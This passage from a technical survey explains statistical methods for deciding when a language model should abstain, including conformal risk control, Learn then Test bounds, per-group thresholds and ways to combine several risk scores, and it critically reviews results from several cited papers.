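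The comparison of trained abstention with semantic entropy showed that TruthRL's advantage over an external threshold comes mostly from better answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose TAPS, which trains the model only to answer correctly and uses an external threshold to decide when to abstain. They compared TAPS with TruthRL and two other methods: R-Tuning, which trains a model to say whether it is sure, and UCPO, which adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. For each method, they set the external thresholds to give the same coverage. A probe supplied the score for both thresholds. The table shows average error rates among answered questions.

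| Method that trains abstention | Its own error rate | Threshold on the original model | Threshold on a model trained for accuracy (TAPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (A = 0) | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS's lead over TruthRL is less secure than it appears in the table, because the average advantage comes entirely from one model. Across all three values of A, TAPS had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons and was 1.5 points better on average. It was about 5 points better on Qwen3 8B but 0.3 points worse on the other two models. A fair reading is that the two methods are about equally accurate on short factual questions, and that only TAPS lets the operator change the coverage without retraining.

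Training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama. A probe refitted after training kept most of its ability to separate right from wrong answers. A developer should therefore refit the score and choose a new threshold whenever the model changes. Adding a threshold to a model that already abstains is less flexible, because it can only reduce the number of answers.

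### Limiting marginal risk

When nobody can quantify the harm of errors, the operator sets a target risk level instead. The operator can then choose the highest threshold whose observed risk on the calibration set meets the target. The true risk can still exceed the target, because a threshold picked from many candidates may have met it by luck.

For marginal risk, conformal risk control corrects for this. From a list of candidates fixed in advance, it picks the highest threshold that satisfies:

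(total loss of released outputs + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

Here n is the number of calibration examples, and losses run from 0 to 1. With 99 examples and a 10% target, the total loss can be at most 9. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a correct answer or abstention has a loss of 0, the system may answer any number of the 99 questions as long as at most nine answers are wrong.

The extra 1 is the largest possible loss, assigned to the next request because its actual loss is unknown. Suppose the operator had labels for all 100 requests and chose the highest threshold with a total loss of at most 10. If the requests arrive in random order, the next one is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most 10%. The formula never gives a higher threshold than this, because it uses the largest possible loss for the next request. A lower threshold can't increase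 the loss of any request, since an abstention counts as zero, so the limit still holds.

The formula also sets a minimum number of examples for each target. With a 1% target and 99 examples, the system can't give any wrong answers on those examples, and with fewer it has to abstain on everything.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets as well as future requests, so a particular set can give a threshold that is too high. Suppose the loss is binary, all scores are distinct and the base risk is well above the target. With 99 calibration examples and a 10% target, the true marginal risk averages 10%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. It exceeds 15% for roughly one calibration set in 17. With 999 examples, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

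### Limiting selective risk

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) explains why the argument for conformal risk control fails for selective risk. The argument requires a loss that can't increase when the threshold becomes stricter, but selective risk can increase, as the earlier example of ten outputs showed.

A common alternative is to calculate an upper limit on the selective risk and accept a threshold only if that limit meets the target. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one:

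upper limit = observed selective risk + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

Here m is the number of calibration examples the system answers, and δ is the accepted chance that the true risk is above the limit. Suppose 5% of the answers are wrong, δ is 0.1, and the target risk is 10%. With 400 answers, the limit is about 11.1%, which is too high. With 600 answers, the limit falls to just under 10%, which meets the target.

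Hoeffding's inequality works for any loss between 0 and 1, but the Clopper–Pearson limit, which uses the exact binomial distribution, is much tighter for yes-or-no losses. With the same δ, 5 wrong answers out of 100 give a one-sided limit of about 9.1%, so 100 answers are enough where Hoeffding's formula needed 600. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit for models that choose from a fixed list of options.

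Either limit holds for a single threshold chosen in advance, so a search over many thresholds needs one more safeguard. A procedure called Learn then Test supplies it, and both Kotte and Saeed and colleagues use a version that works as follows:

1. List the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest without looking at the calibration labels.
2. Calculate the upper limit at each threshold in that order.
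3. Stop at the first threshold whose limit is above the target.
4. Use the last threshold that passed, or abstain on everything if none did.

Fixing the order keeps the chance of choosing a threshold whose true risk is too high at or below δ, however long the list is. The search can accept such a threshold only if it first accepts the strictest one, and the chance of that is at most δ. Without a fixed order, an operator testing 200 thresholds could divide δ by 200, which would raise the number of answers needed in the Hoeffding example from 600 to 1,659.

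The operator should start the search at a threshold that releases enough answers to pass, and can find one from the scores alone. With a 10% target and δ at 0.1, a threshold that releases fewer than 150 answers can't pass under Hoeffding's limit, even if all of them are right. A search that starts at a threshold with only 20 answers will stop there and never reach looser thresholds that might have passed.

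| | Conformal risk control | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | marginal risk | selective risk |
| What it promises | the risk meets the target on average over calibration sets | the chosen threshold meets the target with probability at least 1 − δ |
| Fewest examples for a 10% target, if all answers are right | 9 | 22 answered (Clopper–Pearson) or 150 answered (Hoeffding), with δ = 0.1 |

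Published names don't always match this table. The method that Kotte calls conformal risk control has the second kind of guarantee.

Both guarantees assume that future requests come from the same source as the calibration examples. The score must also be final before calibration begins. Saeed and colleagues therefore split their labelled data in half, fit the score and propose thresholds on one half, and test the thresholds on the other.

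### Getting more answers from the same data

Other tests can accept a looser threshold than Hoeffding's limit does. The empirical Bernstein limit uses the observed variance of the losses, so it is tighter when most losses are similar. A betting test works differently. It starts with a stake of 1 and, for each calibration answer, multiplies the stake by:

1 + bet × (target − loss)

The bet is between 0 and 0.5 and depends only on earlier answers. With a 10% target and the maximum bet, a right answer multiplies the stake by 1.05 and a wrong one by 0.55, so one error cancels about 12 right answers. A threshold passes if the stake reaches 1/δ. If the true risk is at or above the target, the stake can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

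Kotte compared the tests on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets from 5% to 20%. Hoeffding's limit accepted a threshold in 51 of them, Bernstein's in 72 and the betting test in 80. The betting test helped most when labels were scarce. With a tenth of the data for calibration, it accepted a threshold in 4.2% of combinations, compared with 1.1% for Hoeffding's limit. The advantage disappeared at looser targets. With a 30% target, Hoeffding's limit accepted a threshold in 42 of 179 combinations, the betting test in 41 and Bernstein's limit in 35. Over five splits of the data, only one of the 409 thresholds the betting test accepted exceeded its target on the test set.

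Some researchers have tried to control selective risk on average, as conformal risk control does for marginal risk. One method, linear expectation constraints, picks the highest threshold at which the number of wrong answers is at most target × answers − 1. With a 10% target, this allows up to nine errors in 100 answers. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* gives an exact counterexample in which this rule misses its target.

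The rule can accept a threshold even when the score is useless. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong regardless of their score. Every threshold then has a selective risk of 20%, and the only safe choice is to answer nothing. But in about 11% of calibration sets, the ten answers with the lowest scores are all right, so the rule accepts a threshold.

The paper's own method starts from a threshold already shown to be safe on separate data and raises it past a limited number of calibration examples, with the limit set by the safety margin. The guarantee is sound, but the method adds little coverage when the margin is small. Suppose the starting threshold answers 40% of requests with a 5% error rate, the target is 10%, and there are 999 calibration examples. Even if the operator knew the margin exactly, the method's tighter formula would allow only 20 more examples, which adds at most 2 percentage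 points of coverage.

Lin and Dong accept a weaker guarantee, which holds only as the calibration set grows without limit. Their rule adds a small correction to the constraint and requires the corrected constraint to hold at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one on the list. The list has to leave out very strict thresholds, because with a 15% target the corrected constraint can't hold at a threshold that allows fewer than six answers.

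With that target, they report average error rates of 14.3% on questions about conversations and 13.8% on medical questions. Their method answered 6 to 7 percentage points more questions than one using Hoeffding's limit. But individual splits can exceed the target even when the average is just under it, so Learn then Test with a tight limit is better for an operator who needs assurance about one particular threshold.

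### Whether the target is feasible

Before choosing any of these methods, the operator should check whether the model is good enough for the target. The earlier formula for the minimum abstention rate assumed that the largest possible loss is 1. The same argument works for any largest loss M. If the base risk μ is above the target α for selective risk, then:

minimum abstention rate = (μ − α) / (M − α)

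In the earlier name-extraction example, where μ is 0.24, α is 0.10 and M is 1, this minimum is 15.6%. If the target applies to marginal risk instead, the minimum is (μ − α) / M, or 14%.

The choice of loss affects both μ and M. In the earlier example of 50 claims, if the loss is the share of false claims, the base risk is 2% and a 10% target requires no abstention. If one false claim makes the whole output count as wrong, the base risk is 64% and the system must withhold about 60% of outputs to meet the same target.

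If the base risk stays the same, a lower maximum loss makes a target harder to reach because each withheld output removes less loss. With μ at 0.24 and M at 0.5, the minimum share of outputs that must be withheld rises from 15.6% to 35%.

Halving every loss has the opposite effect, but only because it loosens the target. The base risk becomes 0.12 and the largest loss 0.5, so the minimum falls to 5%. Keeping the original losses and raising the target to 20% gives the same result. An operator who changes the loss scale therefore has to reconsider the target too.

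Kotte suggests setting M to the largest loss in a labelled sample. This is risky if larger losses are possible, because setting M too low overstates the minimum. M = 1 is always safe for losses between 0 and 1. The choice between them made no difference in his tests on names, questions and multiple choice, because every model sometimes failed completely and got a loss of 1.

The estimate of the base risk is also uncertain. With 1,000 labelled outputs, the true minimum could be about 4.3 percentage points lower than the calculated one, at 95% confidence. If the calculated minimum is 15.6%, we can therefore conclude only that the system must withhold at least 11.3%.

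Actual systems usually have to withhold more than the minimum, partly because they rank outputs poorly. Even a system with a perfect ranking may have to withhold more when losses are graded and few outputs fail completely, because the minimum assumes that every withheld output has the largest possible loss. For example, if losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is 25%, the formula gives a minimum of one third, but a system with a perfect ranking has to withhold half its outputs.

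### Results for four kinds of task

Kotte tested six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets. The tasks were extracting names, answering factual and multiple-choice questions, and turning text into structured JSON records. The table gives the base risk, averaged over five of the models, and the results of the best test for each target. A combination is one model, one dataset and one score.

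| Task | Base risk | Minimum abstention, 10% target | Passed, 10% target | Passed, 20% target | Passed, 40% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 46% | 40.0% | 0 of 81 | 2 of 81 | 28% |
| Factual questions | 62% | 57.8% | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 13% |
| Multiple choice | 42% | 35.6% | 0 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 19% |
| Structured records | 3% | 0% | 19 of 22 | 21 of 22 | nearly all |

The structured records came from templates, which may have made them unusually easy. No combination could meet a 10% target on the other tasks.

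Kotte attributes this to the high base risk, but that is only part of the explanation. The largest model had a base risk of 17% on multiple-choice humanities questions and needed to withhold only 7.8% of outputs, yet it also failed. His search starts at the strictest threshold with at least 20 calibration answers, and none of his three tests can pass a 10% target on so few. Hoeffding's limit needs 150 right answers, Bernstein's 71 and the betting test 49. Starting the search at a looser threshold might have led to more passes.

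The quality of the scores also limited the results. Agreement among ten samples, the best general-purpose score, had an average AUROC of 0.82 on trivia questions but only 0.60 on multiple-choice science questions. Combining several scores raised the AUROC by 0.004 on average and never produced a pass when all of the scores had failed individually.

Using a better model helped more. As the Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 to 14 billion parameters, their average base risk fell from 49% to 36%. The 72-billion-parameter version had a base risk of 24% on names in news text. It passed at a target of 25% and answered everything at a target of 30%.

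Kotte also reports that his method abstained on 7.5% of outputs, compared with about 85% to 87% for thresholds tuned without a guarantee. The comparison is misleading because the first figure covers only the combinations that passed, most of them structured records, while the others cover every task.

### When the data change

A guarantee from a calibration set can fail when the mix of requests changes, even if the model and the threshold stay the same. In the example with error rates of 2% on easier requests and 18% on harder ones, answering everything meets a 10% target only if harder requests are at most half of the total. If they grow to 80%, the error rate rises to 14.8%.

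Kotte tested larger changes by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another, for example from names in news articles to names in social media posts. The error rate among released outputs exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases, and in the other two the model gave almost no answers. With thresholds set on news, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had an error rate of 46% on social media.

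These results are weak evidence about how long a valid guarantee lasts. No combination for names or factual questions passed at 10% in Kotte's main tests, even on the original data, so the transferred thresholds may not have been valid to begin with. The base risk on the new data was also at least 40%, so any system would have had to withhold at least a third of its outputs to reach 10%.

Saeed and colleagues ran a more informative test with small models that choose from a list of options. They included two unrelated datasets in the calibration data to make the thresholds more robust, then tested them under four kinds of change:

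- new subject matter
- different frequencies of the correct options
- requests that no option fits
- option lists that someone had reordered, reworded or extended, or that lacked the right answer

In the last case, an extreme change, the right option is missing, so every answer is wrong and only a system that always abstains can meet a target.

A 10% target was exceeded in 3 to 5 of 27 tests with a learned score that combined several signs of uncertainty, in 5 to 15 with the probability of the most likely option and a threshold from the same procedure, and in 9 to 14 when the model answered only if a conformal prediction set held a single option. A better score and more varied calibration data can therefore make such failures less common, but no guarantee covers changes that the calibration data don't represent.

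Saeed and colleagues also measured how far each input was from the calibration data, but they left this distance out of the score. The model often got unfamiliar inputs wrong under some changes but found them easy under others, and it gave confident wrong answers to some questions that looked familiar. Instead, they used the distance to choose the threshold, setting a stricter one for unfamiliar inputs, but this made little difference to the results.

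A simple check compares how often each option appears in the model's last 50 answers with how often it appeared before. It caught 95% to 99% of changes in how often each option was the correct answer, while detectors based on confidence or input distance missed them. The check needs no labels, but it doesn't show whether the answers have become less accurate.

Measuring accuracy requires new labels. Kotte proves that if only released outputs are labelled, a system cannot guarantee a limit on their loss under arbitrary changes. The first output released after a change might be wrong, and the system cannot find out without releasing it.

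Kotte also built a monitor that uses labels for every output, including withheld ones, and releases an output only at thresholds that currently pass. In the 16 transfers, it never exceeded the target, but only because it abstained on nearly everything. It did release answers where the target was feasible. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it released 65% of structured records under a 10% target and 97% of outputs for names in news text under a 40% target.

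Few operators can label every output, but they can label a random sample of both released and withheld outputs at regular intervals. The combined sample gives the new base risk, which determines the new minimum abstention rate. If that rate is acceptable, the operator can choose a new threshold from fresh examples. Otherwise, they need a better model or a looser target.

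## Using one score or one threshold across several tasks

Many operators use the same model to answer questions, summarise documents and chat with customers. A single risk score and threshold would be easier to maintain than separate ones for each task, but this works only if outputs with equal scores are equally bad, whatever the task. Most of the scores described so far don't have this property.

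### What a score of 0.1 means

Suppose three outputs each get a risk score of 0.1:

- For an answer, the score is semantic entropy. A value of 0.1 can mean that about 98% of the sampled answers agree, but all of them could still be wrong.
- For a summary, the score is one minus the mean support. A value of 0.1 can mean that one sentence in ten is unsupported, which makes the summary inconsistent under the strict definition.
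- For a chat reply, the score comes from Perspective API. If 2% of this system's replies are toxic, the earlier correction turns a score of 0.1 into a probability of about 0.2%.

Even within one task, changing the prompt can change the error rate at a given threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* set a threshold for Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice science questions, with a target error rate of 10%. At that threshold, 7.3% of released answers were wrong with the original prompt, compared with 20.3% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Recalibrating for the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7% but reduced coverage from 67.4% to 36.0%.

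Some developers replace each score with its rank within the task, so that 0.9 always means "riskier than 90% of this task's outputs". A single threshold then gives every task the same coverage but leaves the risks unequal. If 40% of summaries are inconsistent, withholding the riskiest tenth leaves at least a third of the released summaries inconsistent, even with a perfect ranking.

Scores from different tasks become comparable when each is the probability of a named event, such as "this summary contains at least one unsupported sentence". An operator can estimate these probabilities from labelled outputs by recording what share of the outputs in each score range were bad. Outputs with equal probabilities then fail equally often, but their failures can differ in harm. A 10% chance of a wrong quiz answer is less serious than a 10% chance of a threat.

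To compare harm, the operator also needs explicit costs. Dividing the expected loss by the loss from abstaining turns Chow's rule into a common score:

common score = probability of failure × loss if it fails / loss from abstaining

The threshold is 1 for every task. The table uses invented losses and a 10% probability of failure in each row.

| Failure | Loss if it happens | Loss from abstaining | Highest acceptable probability | Common score at 10% |
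|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quiz answer | 0.1 | 0.02 | 20% | 0.5 |
| Inconsistent summary | 0.4 | 0.05 | 12.5% | 0.8 |
| Toxic reply | 1 | 0.02 | 2% | 5 |

The system releases the answer and the summary but withholds the reply. A model trained to predict the expected loss directly would also work and wouldn't need a separate probability estimate. Either way, someone has to choose the losses, and toxic replies vary so much in severity that they may need several rows.

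### One kind of uncertainty for three kinds of failure

Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, tested whether uncertainty in Llama 2 models could be used to decide when to abstain because an answer would be wrong, a question was unanswerable or a reply would be unsafe. They compared measures based on token probabilities with a count of hedge words such as "perhaps" and "maybe".

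The table gives the AUROC for the versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. AttaQ and AutoDAN are sets of prompts written to provoke harmful replies.

| What the score should detect | Test set | Improbability of the whole reply | Semantic entropy | Hedge words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | TriviaQA | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
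| Unanswerable questions | SelfAware | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Unsafe replies | AttaQ | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Unsafe replies | AutoDAN | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.41 |

No measure worked for all three failures. Semantic entropy was best at detecting wrong answers to trivia questions, but it was no better than chance on school mathematics. Hedge words caught nearly half of the unanswerable questions, but using them also meant refusing 10% of the answerable ones. They were useless for the other two failures.

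The probability-based measures identified unsafe replies well only after RLHF. Before RLHF, they mostly performed near or below chance. After RLHF, withholding the most uncertain 10% of replies raised the share of safe ones from 92.5% to 99.4% on AutoDAN and from 92.1% to 95.1% on AttaQ. These figures imply that about seven in ten of the withheld replies were unsafe on AutoDAN, but only about three or four in ten on AttaQ.

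A likely explanation is that RLHF had taught the model to refuse harmful requests in stock phrases, to which it assigns high probability. An improbable reply to a harmful prompt would then mean that the model had failed to refuse. Low probability would not indicate harm on ordinary requests, where a harmless reply such as a bedtime story is also improbable. Tomani and colleagues tested safety only on prompts designed to cause harm, so their results don't support using the same threshold for all of a chatbot's traffic.

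Later studies also found that these measures miss some failures. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* found that output confidence barely separated answerable from unanswerable questions. Phillips and colleagues found that some wrong answers had zero semantic entropy. *Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (Sharma, Tapas and Patra, 2026) argues that low uncertainty does not guarantee that an answer is safe or correct, and adds separate checks for other risks.

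### When a pooled target hides a failing task

Even when scores are comparable across tasks, a single target for all tasks can be misleading. Suppose a system releases 900 answers and 100 summaries, and 4% of the answers are wrong while 40% of the summaries are inconsistent. Then 36 + 40 = 76 of the 1,000 outputs are bad, or 7.6%. The system meets a pooled target of 10%, although its summaries fail at four times that rate. With the same answers, up to 64% of the summaries could be inconsistent before the pooled rate exceeded the target.

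The pooled rate also changes with the mix of tasks. It rises to 13% if summaries go from a tenth of the outputs to a quarter.

A pooled error target is reasonable when a bad summary and a wrong answer are equally harmful and the same people rely on both. In that case, only the total number of bad outputs matters, and a single threshold on accurate error probabilities releases the most outputs for a given pooled error rate. A pooled target is a poor choice when different people depend on each task, because a lawyer who reads the summaries, for example, does not benefit from accurate answers to customers.

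Giving summaries their own 10% target requires withholding at least 34 of the 100, even if the score ranks them perfectly, and collecting enough labelled summaries to set a separate threshold.

### A threshold for each group

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* sets thresholds for groups of requests, which could be tasks, subjects or levels of difficulty. The operator arranges the groups in a tree, with all requests at the top and more specific groups below. The method then works as follows:

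1. Divide δ, the accepted chance of choosing an unsafe threshold, by the number of groups.
2. For each of the most specific groups, find the loosest threshold at which the Clopper–Pearson limit on selective risk meets the target.
3. Remove the calibration examples that these groups would answer, and set the threshold for the next level up on the rest. The remaining examples are usually harder, so a threshold set on all of them would be too loose.
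4. For a new request, try the threshold of its most specific group first. If the score is too high, or the group had too few examples to get a threshold, try the next level up. Abstain if no level allows an answer.

The paper's main test uses 1,172 science questions from the ARC Challenge benchmark, with a target error rate of 10% and δ at 5%. The questions have only one subject, so the paper groups them as easy, medium or hard by the model's own risk score. The table shows how often the error rate on the test half exceeded the target over 500 random splits.

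| Model | Over target, one threshold | Coverage, one threshold | Over target, grouped | Coverage, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 11.0% | 84.9% | 0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.0% | 69.5% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.4% | 29.4% | 3.0% | 8.4% |

The single threshold missed its target more often than the 5% that δ allows. The paper attributes this to the small calibration set, but another likely cause is that the procedure picks the loosest passing threshold out of 100, whereas Learn then Test stops at the first failure. The grouped method picks thresholds the same way, so its formal guarantee is also weaker than stated.

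The grouped method was also more cautious than necessary. Its error rate averaged about 2% for Qwen and Llama, far below the 10% target. Without dividing δ among the five groups, Qwen's coverage would have risen from 47.8% to 58.4%, and still no split would have exceeded the target.

The case for group thresholds is clearer when the mix of requests changes. In another experiment, the calibration questions were divided equally among easy, medium and hard, but half of the test questions were hard. A single threshold exceeded the target in 47% of splits for Qwen and 32% for Llama. Separate thresholds for the three levels, without the tree, never exceeded it for either model. When the paper used a different model's scores to define difficulty, the single threshold still exceeded the target in 31% to 39% of splits across all three models, compared with 2% to 7% for the separate thresholds.

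However, much of the grouped method's benefit comes from answering fewer questions. When the paper's single threshold was lowered until the model answered the same share of questions as with the grouped method, the two methods protected the worst-off group about equally well in five of six comparisons. The grouped method's practical advantage is that it finds this cautious setting automatically.

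This comparison is weak evidence about using separate thresholds for separate tasks. The groups were ranges of the same score that the threshold applies to, so group thresholds could do little that a single threshold couldn't. Across tasks, the same score can correspond to very different probabilities of error, such as a wrong answer in one task and an inconsistent summary in another. Separate thresholds should help more in that case.

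Each group also needs its own labels. With δ at 5% and a 10% target, a single group can't pass with fewer than 29 answers, even if all of them are right. With five groups, each needs at least 44. The paper measured how Llama's coverage on ARC grew with the number of labelled questions, and whether labels from MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark, could make up for missing ones:

| Labelled ARC questions | Coverage, ARC labels only | Coverage, with MMLU-Pro labels added |
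|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 32.7% |
| 50 | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 35.8% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 41.7% |

Adding labels borrowed from a harder task helped when there were 50 or fewer ARC labels. With 100 or more, it hurt, because the harder questions made the threshold too strict. Labels from an easier task would have made the threshold too loose, which is more dangerous. An operator who adds a new task should therefore plan to label at least a few hundred of its outputs.

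### Combining several scores for one request

A single output can also carry several risks at once. In the earlier example of the neighbour's brakes, suppose the model's reply has a 5% chance of being wrong and an 80% chance of being harmful. Three common ways of combining the scores give different decisions:

| Rule | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights, threshold 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.425 | release |
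| Maximum, threshold 0.5 | 0.80 is above 0.5 | withhold |
| Separate thresholds, 0.2 for error and 0.02 for harm | 0.80 is above 0.02 | withhold |

The reply passes under the weighted sum because its accuracy offsets its harm. With the same threshold, harm would need a weight above 0.6 to change the decision. A sum makes sense when the weights are losses. With the earlier losses of 0.1 for a wrong answer and 1 for a toxic reply, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.80 = 0.805, far above the loss of 0.02 for abstaining. This assumes that the two losses add up, which may not hold here because incorrect instructions for disabling brakes could be less dangerous than correct ones.

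Taking the maximum of the scores prevents a low score from offsetting a high one, but it applies the same limit to every risk. A threshold of 0.5 would allow a reply with a 40% chance of being harmful. A threshold of 0.02 would block almost every answer, because few answers have less than a 2% chance of being wrong. Dividing each score by its own threshold before taking the maximum gives the same decisions as using separate thresholds.

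Separate thresholds are the safest default when the operator can't quantify the harm of each failure. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* also used separate thresholds for answerability and correctness. Their disadvantage is that false alarms accumulate. If five detectors each wrongly flag 5% of acceptable outputs, independently of each other, the system withholds 23% of acceptable outputs.

Sharma and colleagues built a system with five detectors, which check for unsafe content, low confidence, questions beyond the model's knowledge, unsuitable tone and repetition. Any one of them can make the system abstain. The system runs the checks that need less compute first, which cut the average delay from 118 to 43 milliseconds. In its strict mode, the system caught every unsafe prompt in a test of 600, but half of the prompts it blocked were safe.

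The thresholds also vary by subject, with stricter safety limits for medicine than for creative writing. On a set of prompts labelled by subject, switching from fixed thresholds to subject-specific ones reduced false alarms from 15 to 3 and raised the share of unsafe prompts caught from 80% to 98%. Judging by the published figures, this set had fewer than 60 unsafe prompts, so the improvement is uncertain.

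The formulas also need checking before anyone reuses them. The confidence detector's score rises with the model's uncertainty, but under the printed rule the system abstains when the score is below the threshold. Unless an unstated step reverses the score, the system would withhold the answers the model is most confident about. The safety score averages three checks, so it has the same weakness as the weighted sum. If a politely worded attack triggered only one check, as it might, the average would be a third of that check's score.

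### Scores in order of priority

A system with several detectors may need different responses to different risks, such as refusing a harmful request but only adding a warning to an uncertain answer. Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiRisk*, propose a method for setting the thresholds in such a system:

1. The operator ranks the scores by priority and assigns an action to each, such as refusing, adding a warning or generating a new reply.
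2. The operator gives each action a cost and a budget, which is the highest average cost per request they will accept for that action.
3. Using a calibration set, the method finds the strictest threshold for the top-priority score that keeps the cost of its action within budget.
4. It then does the same for the next score, counting only requests that passed the earlier thresholds, and continues down the list.
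5. For a new request, the system checks the scores in order. The first score above its threshold determines the action. If none is above, the user gets the original output.

For example, suppose a refusal costs 1, with a budget of 0.2, and a warning costs 0.5, with a budget of 0.1. The calibration set has 99 requests. As in conformal risk control, the method adds the largest possible cost for the next request:

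(total cost of the action + largest possible cost) / (n + 1) ≤ budget

The total penalty for refusals can be at most 19, so the system refuses the 19 requests with the highest harm scores. Of the remaining 80, it adds warnings to the 19 with the most uncertain answers, because 19 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 10. It releases the other 61 unchanged. If penalties vary between requests, the method also makes a small correction for uncertainty in the earlier thresholds.

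In symbols, let Sⱼ be the score with priority j, λⱼ its threshold and Vⱼ the cost of its action. The loss that the budget limits is:

Lⱼ = Vⱼ if S₁ ≤ λ₁, …, Sⱼ₋₁ ≤ λⱼ₋₁ and Sⱼ > λⱼ, and 0 otherwise

Joshi and colleagues prove that the average of Lⱼ stays within its budget, in the same sense as in conformal risk control. If the scores are continuous and a few other conditions hold, the average is also close to the budget.

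The budgets therefore limit the use of refusals and other actions, but do not directly limit harm in the released text. In the example, the system refuses 19 of the 99 requests whether 50 of them would lead to harmful replies or none would. In the first case, at least 31 harmful replies reach users. Cutting the refusal budget from 0.2 to 0.05 would reduce the refusals to four and release more harmful text. The paper's abstract calls these limits "safety constraints", which could easily mislead an operator into choosing a small budget to make the system safer.

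The method's objective is to minimize the cost of the outputs released unchanged. If the operator defines that cost as harm, the method searches for the least harmful system that the refusal budget allows. This resembles fixing the coverage and minimizing the risk, and it doesn't guarantee any particular level of harm.

The paper's experiment used an objective of a different kind. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training models to be helpful and harmless, with 500 questions for calibration and 500 for testing. The researchers ranked three scores:

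- the average probability, according to Llama Guard 3, that the reply involves violent crime, indiscriminate weapons or self-harm
- the average probability that it involves non-violent crime, defamation or privacy violations
- the perplexity of the reply

All three triggered the same refusal. A separate model rated how unhelpful each refusal and each original reply was, and the researchers used these ratings as the costs. They varied one budget at a time from 10% to 50% of the largest cost and averaged the results over ten random splits.

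MultiRisk kept the cost of refusals close to each budget. The average cost of released replies was lower than with a version of Learn then Test that corrects for testing many thresholds. This comparison favours MultiRisk because withheld replies add nothing to this cost. Learn then Test stays further below each refusal budget, so it tends to release more replies, which raises their total cost. The experiment didn't measure how many released replies were harmful, so it shows that MultiRisk controls refusals as intended, but not that it makes the system safer.

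An operator who needs a limit on harmful text has to measure the released outputs directly, and Learn then Test can do this for several kinds of failure at once. The search works as before, except that each candidate is a combination of thresholds and passes only if the upper limit on every kind of failure meets its target. Because a combination has to pass every check, the operator doesn't have to divide δ by the number of checks.

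The strictest failure target determines how many labels are needed. With δ at 5%, a 1% limit on harmful replies requires at least 299 released outputs, all labeled harmless, which is about ten times as many as a 10% limit on wrong answers requires.
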